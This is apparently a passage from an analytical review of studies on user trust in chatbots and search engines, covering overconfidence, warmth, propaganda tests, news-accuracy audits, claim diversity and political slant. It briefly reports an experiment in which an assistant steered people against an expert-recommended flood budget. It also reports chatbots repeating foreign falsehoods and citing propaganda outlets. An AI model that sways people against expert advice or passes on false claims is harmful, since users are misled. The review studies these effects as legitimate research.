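| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (Yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (No) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

After searching, people were about as confident in their answers about traction, which 14 percent got right, as in their answers about melatonin, which 95 percent got right. Many of the correct answers before searching were probably guesses, so people didn't lose much knowledge, but they stopped being aware that they were guessing.

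The correct answer to both questions on which people got worse was "no." A web page or chatbot reply about a treatment may devote more space to how the treatment is supposed to work than to whether it does, which could make "yes" seem more likely. This is a guess, since there were only two questions of each kind.

Participants' rise in confidence seems to come from searching in general, though a chatbot may make it easier to become confident. Some participants' comments do suggest that the chatbot contributed to misplaced confidence. One said, "with the AI, you have much more reliable answers", and then got the question wrong. But people who used only the chatbot were right on 13 of 17 attempts, almost the same rate as people who used only web search (20 of 26). On the two questions where most people ended up wrong, only four of 44 attempts relied on the chatbot alone. People who used both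 tools did worst (21 of 45), but they tended to use both on the questions they knew least about.

The two tools differed more clearly in how people checked. People using web search often looked at an article's source or age. In the 17 attempts with the chatbot alone, Mayerhofer and colleagues counted only one person as checking. This person asked for studies that supported the answer, and got the question right. The chatbot gave no sources, and nobody asked it where its information came from.

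Even so, attempts with some checking were no more likely to end in a correct answer (a correlation of 0.03). This doesn't rule out a benefit from checking, because people checked more when they used both tools, which was usually on the harder questions. Also, the most common check was a quick judgement of whether a source looked respectable, which doesn't show whether its claim is true.

### Fewer clicks don't prove misplaced trust

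Outside experiments, researchers can see which links people click but usually can't tell whether they believe a wrong answer. Lieb describes a Pew analysis of the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, 58 percent of whom made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. People were less likely to click on a result when the page had a summary, and they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary.

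Leaving the page without clicking a link doesn't necessarily mean that a person trusts the summary too much. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has no need to click if the summary gives the right time, so leaving is appropriate reliance. It is overreliance only if the summary was wrong and the person believed it, and browsing records don't show whether either was true.

The searches with a summary may also have differed from those without. Google decides which searches get a summary, and if it favours simple factual questions, people might have clicked less on those pages even without one. A fair test would show or hide the summary at random for the same searches.

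Clicks are a poor measure of whether people check answers. People click on links to shop, to read for pleasure or because a page of links gives them no other way to find an answer. Someone who doesn't click may still doubt a summary and look elsewhere, or decide that the question doesn't matter enough to pursue. It is more worrying that people rarely click on cited sources, because references can raise trust even when they are irrelevant, and people who never open them can't discover that. To know how much harm this does, researchers would have to check how often the summaries are wrong and ask people what they believed after reading them.

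### Trust, warmth and good judgement

None of these studies found that trust in chatbots helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearest evidence comes from Yazan and colleagues' six questions. The table shows how several factors were related to a participant's odds of choosing the correct answer. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved. Each value is for an increase of one standard deviation in the factor, except for warmth. Asterisks mark significant results.

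| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72* | 0.69* | 1.06 |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21* | 2.48* | 0.84* |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.42* | 0.64* | 0.91 |
| Knowing AI terms such as "hallucination" | 0.86 | 1.51* | 1.15 |
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | 1.93 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

People with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Trust predicted whether people agreed with the chatbot, but not whether they were right to agree. If the chatbot had been right nine times out of ten, the more trusting participants would probably have done better overall, but only because agreeing would usually have been correct. People who felt familiar with the topic showed much the same pattern.

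Knowledge of AI terms is the most promising factor in the table. People who rated their knowledge higher gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong and did not do clearly worse when it was right. But these were self-ratings, and their overall relationship with accuracy just missed significance (P = 0.064).

There is even less evidence about human-likeness, since none of the studies tested whether people who found a chatbot more human-like were better or worse at judging its answers. In the conversations Bean and colleagues read, two people seemed to rely on the chatbot because they saw it as human-like, which is too few to support any conclusion. One of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

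Warmth is the closest thing to human-likeness that Yazan and colleagues varied. They conclude that it leads people to agree with wrong answers in particular, because it had a significant effect on agreement only when the answer was wrong. Under their model, a warm manner raised a typical participant's chance of accepting a wrong answer from about 35 to 53 percent.

But warmth seems to have increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much. It multiplied the odds of agreeing by 2.05 when the chatbot was wrong and by 1.93 when it was right, though the second result was just short of significance (P = 0.057). When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the effect was smaller and not significant (P = 0.077). If warmth matters, it probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth didn't significantly change people's accuracy or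 how often they checked.

The same team's next experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), is a further reason for caution. In it, 407 people decided whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards. Warmth made no detectable difference to these decisions, but on its own it made the assistant less persuasive, as measured by changes in people's confidence.

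The researchers describe this as deferring to AI over experts, but the experts had no chance to reply, and the assistant ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. The same arguments might have been just as persuasive from a person or on a printed page. Neither side had the right answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake.

In both experiments, the warm chatbot was supposed to give the same information as the neutral one. But the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice. So even if a friendly manner doesn't make people less careful, a friendly chatbot may give them more errors to catch.

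## How chatbots and search engines compare in tests of accuracy and balance

Many users see chatbots as less biased than search engines, but only tests of the tools can show whether those users are right. In one test, chatbots were better than search engines at rejecting foreign propaganda. In another, a basic web search turned up a wider range of claims than any of the chatbot models tested. Audits of chatbots' answers about the news have also found many factual mistakes and many references that don't support the text.

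Whether these results show that chatbots are "unbiased" depends on what the word means. People use it in at least four senses, and an answer can be biased in one sense but not in the others.

| Meaning of "unbiased" | An answer that fails |
|---|---|
| Free of commercial influence | Recommends a sponsor's painkiller when a cheaper one works equally well |
| Politically even-handed | Lists only the drawbacks of a minimum wage, all of them real |
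| Broad in viewpoint | Gives one explanation for a war whose causes historians dispute |
| Factually accurate | Blames Ukraine for an attack that Russia carried out |

Mendel and colleagues asked separately whether results benefit advertisers, but their general question about bias let respondents choose the meaning.

### Rejecting foreign propaganda

In August 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR published a direct comparison of chatbots and search engines, which it made with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. After Russia shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots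 beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the counts.

| What NPR scored | Number | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | Not challenging the false story | 12 (6.7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | Relevant links offering only false information | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above the results | 62 | Not specified | A higher rate than for the links |

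The rule was lenient toward search engines, since a page with several false links and one correct one would pass. Someone who clicked on a single link could easily land on a false one, so users might be misled more than 15 percent of the time. The chatbots' 6.7 percent failure rate also makes them look slightly better than they were. They debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, but roughly 30 answers neither failed nor clearly debunked it.

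The wording of the questions probably helped the chatbots. A search engine looks for pages that match the query, and a page claiming that Ukraine bombed the monastery matches closely. A chatbot can reply that the question's premise is false, as all six did in this case. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links. The test is weak evidence about everyday searches, but someone who has just seen a false story on social media may well type in such a question.

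Thirty stories is also a small sample. Because every tool got the same questions, the 18 search failures could have come from as few as five stories and the 12 chatbot failures from as few as two. Another set of stories might have produced a noticeably different gap.

The results for AI summaries depended heavily on the search engine. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and answered most of them correctly. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, while DuckDuckGo's summaries fell in between. These results therefore don't show that Google's summaries, which far more people see, are worse than its links.

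Much of chatbots' success may also depend on human fact-checkers. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others. In it, models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of those that no such fact-checker had addressed. A chatbot may therefore do worse on a new rumour that nobody has checked.

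NewsGuard's own audits have found higher failure rates. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2026) tested 11 leading AI tools on ten false claims in January 2026, and the tools repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time and seven Chinese ones 53 percent of the time. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so the 53 percent is not a rate of false statements. Neither audit compared chatbots with ordinary search results, so they don't contradict the NPR test, but they suggest that the failure rate depends a lot on the questions and the scoring.

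### Mistakes in news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a much larger audit of chatbots, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

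The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts this figure in its headline, but "misrepresent" is too strong for some of the problems. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and they included giving no source. A correct answer without a source leaves the reader with nothing to check, but it doesn't misrepresent the news. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, and missing context affected 14 percent.

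Some answers failed in several ways. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact. It attributed them to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

The error rate also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Someone who mostly asks about settled facts could reasonably find chatbots more reliable than the overall figures suggest.

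The audit didn't include a search engine. Its questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would add, so the results are harder to apply to ordinary use. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work. They know that work well, but broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and have an interest in the outcome.

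In the BBC's own tests, the share of chatbot answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. The public may still have trusted chatbots more than their accuracy justified. The EBU and BBC cite a separate BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

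*NewsBench* (2026), published in October, tested newer models with 3,135 prompts. It scored neutrality, factual accuracy and the quality of sources separately.

| Chatbot | Answers with at least one false claim | Average source quality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | Between 74.3 and 81.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A little over 40% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 73.7 |

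These rates can look worse than they are because one false claim is enough to fail a long answer. Grok's answers averaged about 19 claims, and about 3.6 percent of the claims were false, but only 57 percent of the answers passed. A reader looking for one particular fact will usually get it right, but one who accepts everything in an answer will often pick up a mistake.

Gemini came last in the broadcasters' audit, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, but in *NewsBench* it was the only model to rank in the top two for all three of neutrality, accuracy and source quality. This suggests that a ranking of chatbots can go out of date within about a year, although the audits used different questions and measures, so the results don't show how much Gemini improved.

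### Good sources and true answers

*NewsBench* found no tendency for chatbots with better sources to make fewer mistakes. Claude had the best sources and one of the highest error rates. ChatGPT's sources were about as good as Grok's, yet Grok's answers were almost five times as likely to contain a false claim. A chatbot can misread a good source or add a claim that isn't in it.

Chatbots that cite sources more often are not always more accurate either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 97.8 percent of its answers and was accurate 85.0 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages in only 84.7 percent of its answers but was accurate 93.7 percent of the time. Across six models, the correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, which was not significant. Six models are too few to rule out a fairly strong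 relationship, but the exceptions are large enough to make citations an unreliable sign of accuracy.

Some references also lead to propaganda. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine.

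Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) provide the best evidence on Google's AI summaries in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 claims. The pages Google cited did not support 11.0 percent of these claims. Usually the page left out the information rather than contradicting it, so many of the unsupported claims may still be true.

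The cited websites were more credible, on average, than the first-page results shown with them, and nearly 30 percent did not appear among those results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), however, cites an earlier study in which the summaries drew more on user-generated content, such as anonymous social media posts, than ordinary results did. Both findings could be right, since the studies used different queries and a high average can include some poor sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of whether they supported the claims, so better websites don't guarantee a faithful summary.

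### How wide a range of claims people see

An accurate tool can still leave out most of what there is to know about a topic. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the range of claims from 27 language models with the range from a simple Google search. They chose 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy". They used a language model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program to group claims that meant the same thing.

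Simply counting the groups would be misleading, because a claim that appears once in a thousand answers would count as much as one that appears in all of them. Wright and colleagues therefore used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure how varied the species in a habitat are. If *p* is the share of all claims that belong to a particular group, the formula is

D = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

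where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Suppose a tool makes four different claims about a topic, each a quarter of the time. Its diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 85 percent of the output and the other three 5 percent each, the diversity is only about 1.8, because someone using the tool will mostly see the same claim.

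| Source of the claims | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models given web pages to draw on | 1,596 |
| Most varied model (GPT-5) | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

The search results were 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5's output, even though the researchers typed in only the name of the topic. They consider this difference a minimum because their sample captured a smaller share of the variety on the web than of the variety in the models. A larger sample would probably have widened the gap.

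The method may also have favoured search. The models with web access drew on the top 20 results, while the search baseline used 40, so the models had fewer pages to find claims in. In a check, the program that grouped the claims left about 14 percent of them out of groups they belonged in. If it sometimes treated two wordings of one claim as different claims, web pages by dozens of authors would look more varied than they are.

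A larger problem is that the study doesn't reflect everyday use, since almost nobody reads 40 web pages about democracy or asks a chatbot about it 200 times. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it measures what a whole population might see. One person may open a single page, and a chatbot's answer might well contain more points of view than that page. The population-wide result still matters, because if millions of people get similar answers, they may gradually stop sharing rarer knowledge.

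The models' answers have become more varied over time, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 improved the most over their predecessors. Within the study, though, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of the standard account. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that leading models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid.

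Some of the missing knowledge is local. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local version significantly better for none. A user who asks in English would be unlikely to notice this.

Variety alone does not show that a tool's answers are good or balanced. The method counts false claims the same as true ones, so a tool could score higher by inventing claims. A tool could also make hundreds of different claims that all support one side.

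### Political balance

*NewsBench* gives the clearest example of a tool that is accurate but not even-handed. ChatGPT made the fewest factual mistakes, but about a quarter of its answers failed on neutrality. Its slant was 15.5 times to the left and Grok's was 4.2 times to the right, which apparently means that answers slanted in that direction outnumbered those slanted the other way by that factor. An answer can contain only true statements and still lean to one side because of which ones it includes.

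Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99 percent of the sources that chatbots cited in a fact-checking study had a good credibility rating, but the mix leaned left. The mix still leaned left after the researchers removed PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that the chatbots cited most.

It is unclear why the chatbots cite more left-leaning sources. The models may select them more often, or their search tools may return more of them. The outlets that publish the most fact-checks could also lean left, in which case a chatbot that chose sources only for credibility would produce the same mix. Making the mix even might then require citing weaker sources. A left-leaning list of sources also doesn't prove that the answers themselves are slanted, because a left-leaning newspaper can report accurately that a left-wing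 politician lied.

### Advertising

None of these audits measured commercial influence, although ChatGPT seemed impartial partly because it had no advertisements. Some chatbots now show advertisements, but that doesn't necessarily make their answers less reliable.

Payment that changes a chatbot's answer would be more serious than an advertisement beside the answer, which is easy to see and need not affect the text. If a sponsor could pay for a chatbot to recommend its painkiller, the reader would see one recommendation and no competing products. Every statement about the painkiller could be true, so a test of factual accuracy would not detect the influence. Search engines can favour advertisers too, but a user who sees a labelled link with other links below it can compare them.

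Researchers could test whether a sponsor influences a chatbot's answers by asking the same questions with and without the sponsor and counting how often the sponsor's brand appears. They could then show users the answers and ask whether anything was being promoted, to learn whether users notice the influence.

### What gets lost in a single score

Combining different kinds of bias into one number is a problem even when experts do the scoring. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which 90 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The study used the same four chatbots as *NewsBench* and a similar number of questions, so the two may share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

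Although 90 percent of the answers failed, just under 36 percent contained a factual error. At least 54 percent must therefore have failed only for bias or choice of sources, which a voter looking up a polling date might not care about.

Users' ratings have the same problem and are based on less information. One person might rate ChatGPT as unbiased because it showed no advertisements, and another might rate it as biased because it leaned left. Both could be right about what they noticed, but neither rating would measure how often ChatGPT gets its facts wrong. A survey could separate these judgements by asking whether a tool favours advertisers, whether it favours a political side, how many points of view it offers and how often it is wrong. Researchers could then compare each answer with the results of a test that measures the same thing.
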